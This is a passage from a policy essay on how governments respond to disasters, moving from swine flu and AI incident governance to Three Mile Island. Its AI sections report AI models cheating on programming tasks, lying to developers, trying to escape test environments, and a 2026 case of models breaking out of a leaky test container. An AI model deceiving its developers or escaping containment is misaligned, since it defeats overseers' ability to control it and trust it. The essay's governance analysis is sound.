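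The swine flu case shows how hard it is to judge such decisions fairly. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated and 107 cases of a rare nerve disease had been reported, six of them fatal. Hansen and Tickner say it isn't obvious that Ford overreacted, given what scientists believed at the time, and they are right to use that standard. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu spread. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought this would be too slow, and the committee never properly discussed it. Two studies, one on volunteers and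 one on monkeys, also suggested that the virus was mild. Officials could have known enough to seriously consider storing the vaccine.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed ones, but their count can't support that. Their 88 cases are a list of complaints rather than a sample of regulations, so the 4 false alarms among them don't show how often regulators get things wrong. Leaving out three categories that they excluded for other reasons, 64 cases remain. False alarms make up 4 of those (6 percent) if every unsettled danger proves real, and 36 (56 percent) if every one proves imaginary and regulators acted on all of them. Nor did anyone collect missed alarms by the same method. The agency's earlier volume contained many because its editors looked for them, although they also invited industry to send examples of needless precaution and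 received none they thought suitable.

The definition of "false" is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Hansen and Tickner ask whether a danger existed, but a danger can exist without being large enough to justify the rule. They count Love Canal and the hazardous waste sites covered by Superfund as real risks, regardless of whether spending $13.6 billion on such sites was justified. They also count monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the FDA regards as generally safe. They admit that sorting the cases took some judgement, and that whether a rule is excessive is a "highly subjective question".

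They argue more convincingly that the two errors differ. A needless rule annoys an industry that will complain until somebody checks, they suggest, while a missed danger can go on hurting people who don't know the cause. This is plausible for a costly rule with an organised opponent, as Coffee's account would predict, but it fits their own examples less well. The saccharin warning stayed on American packets until 2000, 23 years after Congress required it, and the FDA approved no new uses of food irradiation for more than a decade.

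If false alarms really were that rare, regulators would probably be too reluctant to act. A minister who almost never restricts something harmless must be waiting for a great deal of proof, even when the possible harm is far larger than the cost of preventing it.

### Whether an AI accident would change anything

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe hope for a warning shot, a smaller accident that frightens governments into acting in time. Others who share the fear think this hope is a mistake. Suppose the eleven overdoses had happened in eleven different hospitals over six months. One hospital might blame a tired nurse, another a software update, another a power cut. Nobody would look for a pattern unless they already suspected that dosing software could fail in this way. By the time an investigator connected the cases, the newspapers would have moved on to other stories and the supplier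 would have released a new version.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that the warnings have already started and that people have dismissed them. AI models have cheated on programming tasks, lied to their developers and tried to escape from test environments, and each attempt makes the next seem less newsworthy. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any survivable disaster will come from a weaker system. Companies could then blame the terrorist who misused it, or say the solution is a smarter AI. They compare this with COVID-19. Scientists could not rule out that a laboratory leak had started the pandemic, yet most of the world did not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous.

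Their evidence that people respond mildly is weaker than it sounds. Most of the escapes happened in contrived laboratory tests, as they acknowledge, and a mild response to a test is little evidence of how people would respond to patients' deaths. A mild response may even be correct if the test has little signal value.

After the Three Mile Island accident, Americans' support for building more reactors fell from about 60 percent to about 45, and opposition rose from about 30 to about 45, according to polls collected in Rosa and Dunlap's *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994). Television networks gave the accident 40 percent of their evening news in the first week. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened less than two weeks earlier, and the plant's owner repeatedly issued reassurances that it then had to retract. Few people understood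 what was happening inside the reactor, which made them more afraid, and in one poll 36 percent expected a mushroom cloud.

Earlier American reactor accidents, including one in 1961 that killed three men, had drawn far less attention, so the amount of harm is a poor guide to the size of the response. Political allies also matter. Nuclear power was about as popular in France as in West Germany, but West Germany's anti-nuclear movement had a partner in the new Green Party, while France's had no comparable ally and failed to stop new plants. A strong response may also not be useful. The US government reorganised the NRC after the accident, but the agency's own later reviews suggested that some inspectors still lacked the technical knowledge to see what needed changing. An official response to a technology that few officials understand may be ineffective by default, and AI is harder to understand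 than a reactor. This evidence comes mainly from one accident in one industry, so it shows that these outcomes are possible but can't establish how likely they are.

Some of the people most afraid of AI expect a strong response to an accident to make matters worse. A frightened official may know that AI is dangerous but not which AI, or why. Countries with the most careful developers may adopt strict rules first, leaving reckless developers elsewhere ahead. A clumsy law could also turn AI researchers against the whole subject of safety. Campaigners for a pause in AI development are more hopeful, provided they persuade people beforehand. They think the public doesn't need to understand the technology if enough people already accept that the right response to an accident is to stop and investigate.

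Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a poor response, but they think it could be useful. American officials who already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq used the attacks of September 11, 2001, as their opportunity, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. Politicians could likewise use a minor AI disaster to ban work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The ban would not target what caused the disaster, but Yudkowsky and Soares would welcome it because they think it is justified anyway. Kuran and Sunstein describe much the same mechanism as a hazard. Both sides could be right about the politics, in which case the disagreement would be about how dangerous superintelligence is.

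The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of these expectations. In *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked several specialists whether it would bring new rules. Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, called it "a clear warning shot" and noted that most existing rules don't cover models a company is still using only internally. Connor Leahy of Control AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, said that people he had spoken to in Washington were "already freaking out quite a bit". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge doubted that the incident alone would lead to regulation, but thought it might after several other alarming events. Kahn and Forlini reported that most governments had so far balked at making safeguards compulsory.

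By late September Ó hÉigeartaigh sounded gloomier. "There are no adults in this room," he told the *New York Times*. The newspaper had interviewed more than twenty lawmakers, technologists and policy experts and concluded that governments were falling behind. According to Parekh's (2026) account of the story in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, one congressman had filed a bill after the break-in to require a way of shutting AI systems down, but could not find enough support for it.

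Two months is too soon to call this neglect. Congress passed the drug law about three months after the thalidomide story broke, but Kefauver had been working on it for years. The Oil Pollution Act took seventeen months. A bill that stalls may also not deserve to pass. American officials had shown in June that they could act quickly, when export controls forced Anthropic to switch off two models for about two weeks over a flaw in the models' safeguards.

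Governments that act quickly may not pass useful rules. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Kahn and Forlini that governments were more likely to restrict open-weight models than to encourage stronger ones. Yet Hugging Face had used an open-weight Chinese model to analyse the attack because the leading American models refused to help.

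## The view that rules should be ready before the accident

People who fear backlash and people who fear neglect mostly assume that officials will improvise their response after an accident. A third group thinks the improvising causes the damage. An official with no staff to investigate and no powers short of a ban may overreact one month and do nothing the next, so this group's remedy for both errors is to prepare before an accident happens.

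This argument predates the incidents of 2026. In October 2024 Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months, and warned that delay could bring "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress without preventing the risks. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also presented preparation as a way to avoid the kind of backlash that nuclear power suffered. Anthropic's eighteen months ended at the end of April 2026, the same month the company announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that firms with early access warned officials about the safety of critical infrastructure.

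### Why improvised responses go wrong

*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think Mythos was a fairly easy case. Owners of important software, such as Mozilla, could use a private version of the model to find and patch weaknesses before attackers did, so a few weeks' notice may have been enough. If a model could help people design biological weapons, a few weeks would achieve very little, because vaccines and stockpiles take much longer to prepare than patches. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and its users can remove the safeguards.

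When such a danger appears suddenly, officials without technical staff and agreed tests can't tell a dangerous model from one that only sounds dangerous, or design a restriction that removes only the danger. Their choices are to crack down or accept the risk. Suppose instead that the health ministry keeps two engineers and a set of 500 test prescriptions with known correct doses. On Monday the engineers run the prescriptions through the AI model alone, and it gets them all right. They then repeat the test in each hospital with the scales attached, and errors appear only with one brand of scale. The minister knows by Monday night what she would otherwise have learned on Wednesday, and most of the forty hospitals lose one day of service instead of three.

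If civilian officials can't do this work, Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect the intelligence agencies or the military to take it over. These agencies lean towards secrecy and central control and have little experience of regulating domestic companies. They might test models in secret, where neither companies nor campaigners could dispute the results. A developer with no legal duty to report that its next model can help design a pathogen may also hesitate to tell a government whose only tool is a ban. Officials would then regulate whatever they happened to hear about, which Leicht and Phillips-Robins call "governance by streetlight", and would lose time they could have spent preparing defences.

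Most of the evidence for this view comes from the summer of 2026. That June, the Trump administration went from a voluntary testing scheme to a ban on Anthropic's most advanced models in less than two weeks, then lifted the ban by the end of the month. It seems to have had no option between the two, but its improvised ban also ended quickly. Leicht responds in *Locked Down* (2026) that officials usually reverse such measures only in part, so some of the control remains. He thinks no sensible developer will now release a frontier model without asking the government first, although no law requires it.

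The claim that companies will keep quiet is still a prediction. OpenAI did disclose the Hugging Face break-in, but five days after Hugging Face had published its own account. Hugging Face had also suspected a leading laboratory and reported the attack to law enforcement. By then, silence would have been risky for OpenAI, so its disclosure is poor evidence of what a company would do about a danger that nobody else had noticed.

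Preparation also costs money in years when nothing happens. In *After Mythos* (2026), Rosen and Covino want Congress to give at least $84 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's main centre of expertise on frontier models. If a serious AI incident happens once every five years, the money is well spent only if preparation makes the response to each one worth at least $420 million more. Preparation could easily be worth that much for a danger like an engineered pandemic, but it may not be for incidents like the break-in.

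### How the description of an accident affects the remedy

Officials with good staff may still pick the wrong rule if they accept a misleading account of what happened. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that people began accepting such an account within a day of OpenAI's disclosure. Both people who fear AI and people who admire it accepted OpenAI's description of models so capable and persistent that they broke out of their test environment to reach a goal. Klonick borrows the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that takes a company's grandest claims about its product at face value.

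Klonick thinks the trouble was an ordinary company that cut corners, not a machine that was too powerful. OpenAI had turned off safeguards for the test and built a container that leaked, and no outsider was checking either the safeguards or the container. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Klonick proposes compulsory incident reports, independent audits of testing, security standards for red-teaming inside companies, and liability for harm to outsiders. On her account, the AI Kill Switch Act that two congressmen promptly proposed is mistargeted, because a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful.

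She adds that the first choice matters because a rule is hard to replace once everyone has adapted to it. Her example is the cookie notice on websites. Hardly anyone thinks these notices work well, but agreeing on something better now is much harder than starting with it would have been.

Klonick is right that the description of an accident affects the remedy, but her own description, "They escaped because someone left the door open," omits that the models got out through a software flaw nobody had known about. A careless company and a very capable model can both be causes of the same accident. A shutdown switch would also have been useful once somebody noticed the attack, but the models took tens of thousands of actions before anyone did. That is a good argument for funding monitoring before switches.

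### Making companies report incidents

Each of the proposed tools is meant to give officials something they lacked in 2026, most basically information. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, already require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that these laws arguably did not cover the break-in. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company often can't know whether all these conditions are met until somebody investigates, and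 the report is meant to start that investigation.

Arnold and Llerena would have companies report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected ability or a security failure, even if it harmed nobody. If a prompt report would hinder containment of the incident, the company could send a simple notice first and a fuller report later. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, defines an incident more neatly. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the company would have to report it within 24 hours. For example, if the company had claimed that its model couldn't help an amateur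 find and exploit software flaws, and an untrained customer then used the model to do so, the company would have to report it.

This definition covers near misses without listing them, but Ortega applied it only to publicly released models. The break-in involved an unreleased model in an internal test, so the scheme would probably have missed it too. In her *Fortune* article *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) calls companies' internal use of their newest models "an enormous blind spot". She suggests running the usual safety tests every quarter on the best model inside each company, whether or not the company plans to release it.

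Aviation has the longest experience with such reports. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes from it that reports should be kept separate from liability, and that airlines, regulators and investigators should be kept separate from one another. Otherwise operators tend to suppress reports, or regulators tend to politicise them. Similarly, a nurse who notices that a dose is ten times too high before giving it will not report the error if she expects to lose her job. Separating reports from liability conflicts with Klonick's wish for liability, although a law could do both by keeping the report out of court and leaving the company responsible for the harm.

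Incident reports are of little use until somebody studies them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports does not in itself reduce risk, and finds that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. Analysis also lagged in nuclear power, where Minarick and Kukielka's review of a decade of reactor reports came out three years after the Three Mile Island accident.

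### An investigator with no rules to defend

The usual model for an AI accident investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. It can compel people to hand over evidence, but it can't write rules. The Federal Aviation Administration does that, so the investigators aren't defending their own work when a crash suggests that a rule was bad.

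*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) recommends permanent bodies of this kind. Its ten case studies cover how the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to new agencies and stricter standards. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen, 2014), a set of slides from the same project, notes that such responses often take a decade or more, partly because the causes are hard to establish. Balleisen wants investigators to have independence, legal authority and money, and he wants somebody to monitor what happens to their recommendations.

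The book is better evidence about how rules change than about whether investigators improve them. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, says that the editors chose cases in which some regulatory change typically followed. Showing that standing investigators help would require comparing similar accidents with and without them.

A body that can only recommend also depends on others to act. In July 2026, the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had to urge Congress to end a months-long standoff over aviation safety measures (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*, Reuters). A careful investigation is also usually too slow for a minister who must decide within days, but her successor can use its findings to judge whether to keep the measures she adopted.

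Investigators of AI accidents would also need evidence that companies may not keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain logs of what the AI system did, documentation and access to the system, and information about the tools it used. If the dosing system records only the dose it recommended and not the weight it received from the scales, its records won't show the lost decimal point.

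### Powers in steps, and when to use them

Once officials know something about an accident, they need measures that fit what they know. The health ministry could require a second nurse to check every dose, then switch the system off in hospitals that use the suspect scales, and only then switch it off everywhere. If a dangerous system would do fifty times as much harm as switching it off everywhere, the minister needs a probability of danger above 2 percent to justify the full shutdown. If a narrower measure does a tenth as much harm as the shutdown and is equally protective, a probability above 0.2 percent is enough. A government with less harmful measures should therefore act on weaker evidence. It will have more false alarms, but each will do less harm.

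For AI, Ortega would let an agency coordinate emergency containment, investigate the cause and then require every relevant developer to make the same repair. He supports each part of his scheme with a similar example from American rules for nuclear power, aviation or dangerous pathogens. These examples are a good reason to think the powers are workable, but they don't measure how many accidents the powers prevented. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes compulsory outside testing of the largest models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

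Officials can also agree in advance on what would trigger each step. Anthropic's 2024 proposal would require stronger safeguards only when a model passed a defined level of dangerous ability. Rosen and Covino would tie warning signs to particular responses and, once an incident passed a set level of severity, call in a council with experts who already had security clearance. The swine flu affair of 1976 suggests how such triggers might help. The neglected proposal to store the vaccine until the flu spread would have set one. If officials had agreed on that plan the year before, anyone who wanted to vaccinate sooner would at least have had to argue against it.

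A threshold can fail if people set it for the wrong danger. Amodei reports that under Anthropic's voluntary rules, requirements that mattered very little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while the rules left out some of the largest risks. Anthropic can rewrite its rules much more easily than a legislature can rewrite a law. The ministry's 500 test prescriptions have the same weakness. If the engineers type in the children's weights by hand instead of using the scales, the dosing system passes every time, and the minister leaves it on.

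Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency adjust the reporting rules as it learns, and asking companies to report surprises as well as listed events. This helps with reports, where a mistake wastes a few hours of somebody's time. It suits a power to block products less well, because companies need to know beforehand what will get them blocked. An investigator needs less foresight, since the accident has already happened.

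### Whether sunset clauses end bad rules

Some rules will be wrong however well officials prepare, so many people want emergency rules to expire. In Texas, a state commission reviews agencies on a rotating schedule. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), each agency first evaluates itself, and then the commission's staff separately analyze its costs and whether the state still needs it. The commission holds public hearings and recommends keeping, reforming or abolishing the agency, which closes if lawmakers do nothing.

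Similar laws spread to about thirty-six American states, and by January 1989 the states had closed 325 bodies, or roughly nine per state. But most agencies survive, and a study by the free-market Mercatus Center found that several states had kept a majority of the statutes and agencies they reviewed, though many were changed. The reviews take time and attract lobbyists, and a 1990 survey by Richard Kearney found that twelve states had given them up.

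The most favourable evidence comes from a 2025 study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, summarised in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. Using some sixty years of data, they found that states' output per person rose by about 27 percent within ten years of adopting sunset laws, with the gains tapering off after about five. That seems implausibly large for an effect of reviewing state agencies, and Jones and Quandt found a meaningfully smaller one when they left out states without a good comparison. *New Research*, from the Cicero Institute, where Quandt works, puts the gain at about $3,000 per person in Tennessee, where administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Results were inconclusive in two other states that put expiry dates on rules, and none of these figures distinguishes bad rules from good ones.

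The best-known example of a time limit on emergency law is discouraging. Parts of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, expired in 2015, and Congress restored them within days. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites this case and describes research by Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel on 1,025 bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. Thirteen percent of the bills with a time limit passed, against 5 percent of those without one. Fagan and Bilgel estimated that adding a sunset clause to a bill with no other time limit raised its chance of passing by about 60 percent. A sunset clause makes the problem worse if legislators accept a doubtful rule because it is temporary and then renew it out of habit.

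Underhill and Ayres tested part of this mechanism on 1,639 American adults, who read proposed laws with or without a sunset clause. The clause did not raise support overall. It made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to accept liberal ones. The experiment doesn't refute Fagan and Bilgel, because legislators, unlike members of the public, bargain with each other and can expect to vote again.

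Underhill and Ayres also describe a stricter version, a conditional sunset, under which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it works. This would suit safety rules, because somebody would have to check which failures a rule had caught before it could continue. But legislatures seldom use conditional sunsets, and a worthwhile rule against a very rare disaster might expire for lack of evidence that it works.

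### Who would hold the powers

A government that can act quickly and precisely can also act that way for bad reasons. Leicht describes how this might happen with the American scheme for testing models before release, which gives the National Security Agency a central role. Once officials see every model first and have four weeks to consider it, they will realise that they can intervene. They can delay a release without refusing it by running the tests slowly and returning calls a few days late. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also suspect that passing an unclear test may depend at least as much on a company's relations with the White House as on safety. Companies can also turn the process to their advantage by helping to write thresholds that their rivals will struggle to meet.

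The best reply is that officials already have such power. In June the administration stopped Anthropic's models with export controls, which weren't designed for that purpose. A law that named the dangers and the evidence required would at least give a company something to appeal to. Amodei would let officials block models only for his four dangers, and would add protections against political favouritism. Leicht would spread the work among civilian agencies, Congress and outside testers, so that no single agency could claim that only it understood the risk. The reply is persuasive where a government can already improvise a ban. Elsewhere, creating the power is a bigger step, and it is safer to start with reports and investigators.

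### Preparing before anyone is frightened

If Coffee is right that an industry can hold off reform until a disaster, it can also hold off preparation for one. Leicht and Phillips-Robins accept that a major American AI law was unlikely in 2026, and would begin with voluntary testing by CAISI. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* on a bill that came amid a series of technology outages, roughly when Coffee's argument would predict.

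Governments sometimes pass rules before a crisis. Balleisen and colleagues mention the American acid rain programme of 1990, which no crisis preceded. The three states' reporting laws also passed before the break-in, with Anthropic's support. But those laws require little. Amodei says this was partly deliberate, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Anthropic therefore asked mainly for transparency, fearing that stricter rules would miss the real dangers. By the time the dangers were clear enough for stricter rules, he thought governments were at least a year behind.

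Work on a blocked reform may still be useful later. Balleisen's slides list a government's previous effort on stalled reforms among the factors that determine whether a crisis brings significant or cosmetic change. Kefauver's drug bill was ready when the thalidomide story broke, but it was mostly about something else. Any bill written before an accident carries that risk.

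## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

People who warn about backlash often cite Three Mile Island. They are roughly right that a reactor partly melted without hurting anyone. They usually add that frightened Americans then turned against nuclear power, and that the country burned coal for decades in place of the reactors it never built. But orders for new reactors had collapsed four years before the accident, and some of the response to it probably made the existing reactors work much better.

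### What failed, and what the inquiry blamed

At about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the plant's second reactor. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to let off pressure, but the valve stuck open and cooling water began to drain away. A control room light seemed to show that the valve had closed, when it meant only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps. Later, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, they also turned off pumps that were shaking so violently that the operators feared an explosion. Without enough cooling water, about half the core melted.

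Some radioactive gas escaped. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* cites NRC estimates that the about 2 million people living within fifty miles received 2 millirem on average, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. The NRC also estimated that someone who stood across the river in the worst spot for six days would have received less than 100 millirem, less than a year of natural background radiation. Long-term studies found no detectable effect on health.

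The radiation may still have had a small effect. Regulators usually assume that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small, with roughly five fatal cancers for every 10,000 rem spread over a population. Two million people received 2 millirem each, or 4,000 rem in total, which implies about two deaths. Several hundred thousand of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect two more.

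President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which reported in October 1979. It concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it mostly blamed the people who had trained them badly and given them a confusing control room. It wrote that the fundamental troubles were "people-related problems and not equipment problems". In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but the reactor was at low power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, asked the company to warn its other customers, but it had not done so by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979.

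A well-aimed response would have retrained operators, redesigned control rooms and made sure that each plant learned of near misses at the others. The commission warned that rules as voluminous as the NRC's could make plants less safe, because people come to worry more about the rules than about the reactor. The NRC did act on training and control rooms, but it also stopped issuing licences until February 1980 and wrote hundreds of new requirements for plants already running or under construction, on subjects ranging from fire protection to containment buildings.

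### Orders had already collapsed

American utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident, which is evidence against the view that the accident ended reactor building in the United States. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, found that 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Koomey's longer account, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, adds that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

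| | Up to 1973 | 1974 to the accident | After the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reactors ordered** | About 40 in 1973 alone | 4 in 1975, 2 in 1978 | None for nearly thirty years |
| **Growth in electricity use** | About 7% a year | Slowing sharply | About 3% a year until the early 1990s |
| **Spare generating capacity** | 15–20% above peak demand | 27% in 1974, 35% in 1975 | 30–41% through 1984 |

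The slowdown in electricity use probably mattered most. A utility that expected demand to keep growing by 7 percent a year from 1973 would have planned for it to roughly triple by 1990. At 3 percent a year, demand would reach only 1.7 times its 1973 level. The 1973 oil shock lowered forecasts from the first rate to the second within a couple of years, leaving utilities with reactors on order that they did not need.

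High interest rates also badly hurt nuclear projects, because a plant earns nothing until it is finished. American rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. A 1978 law opened the electricity market to independent producers, so utilities could no longer count on customers to pay for cost overruns. Many utilities had also started building with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

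Rules had been tightening for most of the 1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) dates the turning point to about 1970. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that the government had to prepare its own environmental study of each reactor, and licensing stopped for eighteen months. Reviews of applications to build a reactor averaged 14 months before the ruling, 40 months for applications already under way when it was issued, and 33 months for later ones. Reviews had begun to lengthen in the late 1960s, however, so the ruling was not the only cause.

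Sixty percent of the reactor cancellations came after Three Mile Island, which can be taken as evidence that the accident halted the growth of American nuclear power. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) argues that it did, and that replacing fossil fuels with reactors could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. The paper starts from an official goal of 1,000 reactors by the year 2000, but that goal dated from when electricity demand was growing 7 percent a year. With a third more generating capacity than it needed, the United States would not have built 1,000 reactors even without the accident.

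The possibility that the accident prevented a later recovery is harder to rule out. Industries do recover from slumps, and this one had no new orders for three decades. But spare capacity was still very high in 1984, and the explosion at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union followed in 1986, which left little time when Three Mile Island could have been the main thing holding utilities back. Hultman and Koomey conclude that the other causes together mattered more for new orders. The dates seem to me to support that, though nobody can test what would have happened without the accident.

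### What happened to half-built reactors

The accident affected reactors that were already under construction far more. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises building costs that Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published in 2016 for 349 reactors in seven countries. These are overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction. American reactors that were unfinished in March 1979 had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that the accident had a distinctive effect on American costs.

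Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected to almost everything about the study. They argued that its overnight costs leave out interest, a large part of the cost of a slow project, and that the figures showing falling costs in South Korea came from the country's own nuclear utility and had not been audited by any outsider. They also said that Lovering and her co-authors had misdescribed their view of the accident. They had never denied that it raised costs, and they thought the longer delays had raised them further through interest, but they did not think it explained the industry's decline.

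The two groups therefore disagree less than their tone suggests, but the figure of 2.8 still overstates the accident's effect. Slow projects are more likely than fast ones to be unfinished on any given day, and they cost more, so the reactors under construction in March 1979 would have looked expensive even without the accident. Costs were also already rising. According to the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy*, they rose by 190 percent among the 48 reactors that utilities started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident. One reactor under construction when the accident happened, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took only six years to build.

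*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 parts. Indirect costs, such as engineering offices, supervisors and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase in construction cost between 1976 and 1987. The rest came from the reactor's materials, equipment and direct labour.

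The amount of steel and concrete workers installed per hour also dropped steeply between 1979 and 1980, and over the whole period it fell five to six times as fast as in the rest of the construction industry. In interviews, workers said they were idle or unproductive for three quarters of their scheduled hours. In a survey at six plants, missing materials and tools accounted for 27 percent of the lost time, which is a problem of bad management rather than regulation.

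Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the increase in the containment building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff interfering with work on site. This figure is nearly useless for judging the response to Three Mile Island, because the building accounts for only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost and most of the increase came after 1987, when the manufacturer adopted a new design with much thicker steel. People sometimes misquote the figure as the share of nuclear costs due to regulation.

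No one can cleanly separate the cost of new rules from the cost of poor productivity. A 1988 federal cost database attributed the rise in indirect costs to new rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, work that crews had to redo, and the low morale that resulted. If the NRC orders a second valve on a pipe before construction, an engineer adds it to a drawing. If the order comes after workers have poured concrete around the pipe, they have to break the concrete, and the electricians booked for that room have to wait, so most of the cost comes from the order's timing. In *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, Pielke thinks the NRC's power to order changes during construction raised costs more than any other regulatory tool after the accident.

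The new emergency rules were meant to get people away from an accident, but they also let a county block a reactor, which nobody seems to have intended. Utilities and local governments had to practise their emergency plans together at least once every two years. Suffolk County, on Long Island, refused to take part, which kept the finished Shoreham reactor from getting a licence. Its owner gave up in 1989, after spending more than $5 billion on a plant that never sold any electricity.

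### What the response improved

The NRC badly needed some of these changes. John Ahearne, who became its chairman in December 1979, recalled in *Three Mile Island and Bhopal* that the agency's emergency centre that year had two rooms and a noisy telephone line to the plant. It had no detailed information about the plant on hand and no plan for who should go there. Operators had trained on a simulator that could not reproduce the accident. American plants now have simulators that copy their own control rooms. Their emergency instructions start from what the instruments show, so operators can keep the core cool before they know what went wrong.

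The industry also started to inspect itself. Nine months after the accident, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies. INPO grades the plants and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. INPO also circulates reports of near misses, as the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had wanted his company to do. Every owner has a reason to care about safety at the country's worst plant, because an accident there would hurt them all.

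INPO keeps its inspection reports confidential. That probably makes staff more candid, but it also lets a company ignore a bad report for a long time. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board that the company's managers were failing, and its two top executives soon left. The industry's self-inspection seems to have worked there only after the NRC used its power to close the plant.

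Since then, American reactors have become far more reliable. They produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000, and have stayed near 90 percent since. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year to fewer than one.

The accident should not get credit for all of these improvements. Most of the increase in output came in the 1990s, when states were opening their electricity markets to competition. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) cites research that found plants became more efficient as a result, with no detectable loss of safety. According to *The Nation*, the NRC was also issuing fewer fines by then, after Republicans in Congress had threatened its budget. Better training and shared reports plausibly helped, but no study cited here isolates their effect.

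The new rules also raised costs at existing plants. *The Nation* cites a 1995 estimate that stricter regulation had eliminated more than 90 percent of owners' expected profits from running them. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, since it predates most of the rise in the plants' output, and many owners later extended their licences.

Suppose the expensive changes added $1 billion to the cost of a reactor that then ran for forty years, and removed every chance of a meltdown. If that chance had been one in 2,200 per year, the higher of the rates that a regulator could reasonably have believed in 1979, the changes would prevent 0.018 meltdowns on average. They would be justified only if a meltdown did more than $55 billion of damage. At Rasmussen's rate of one in 20,000, the damage would have to exceed $500 billion. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, so rebuilding half-finished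 reactors made sense only if it prevented a much worse kind of accident, in which the radiation escapes.

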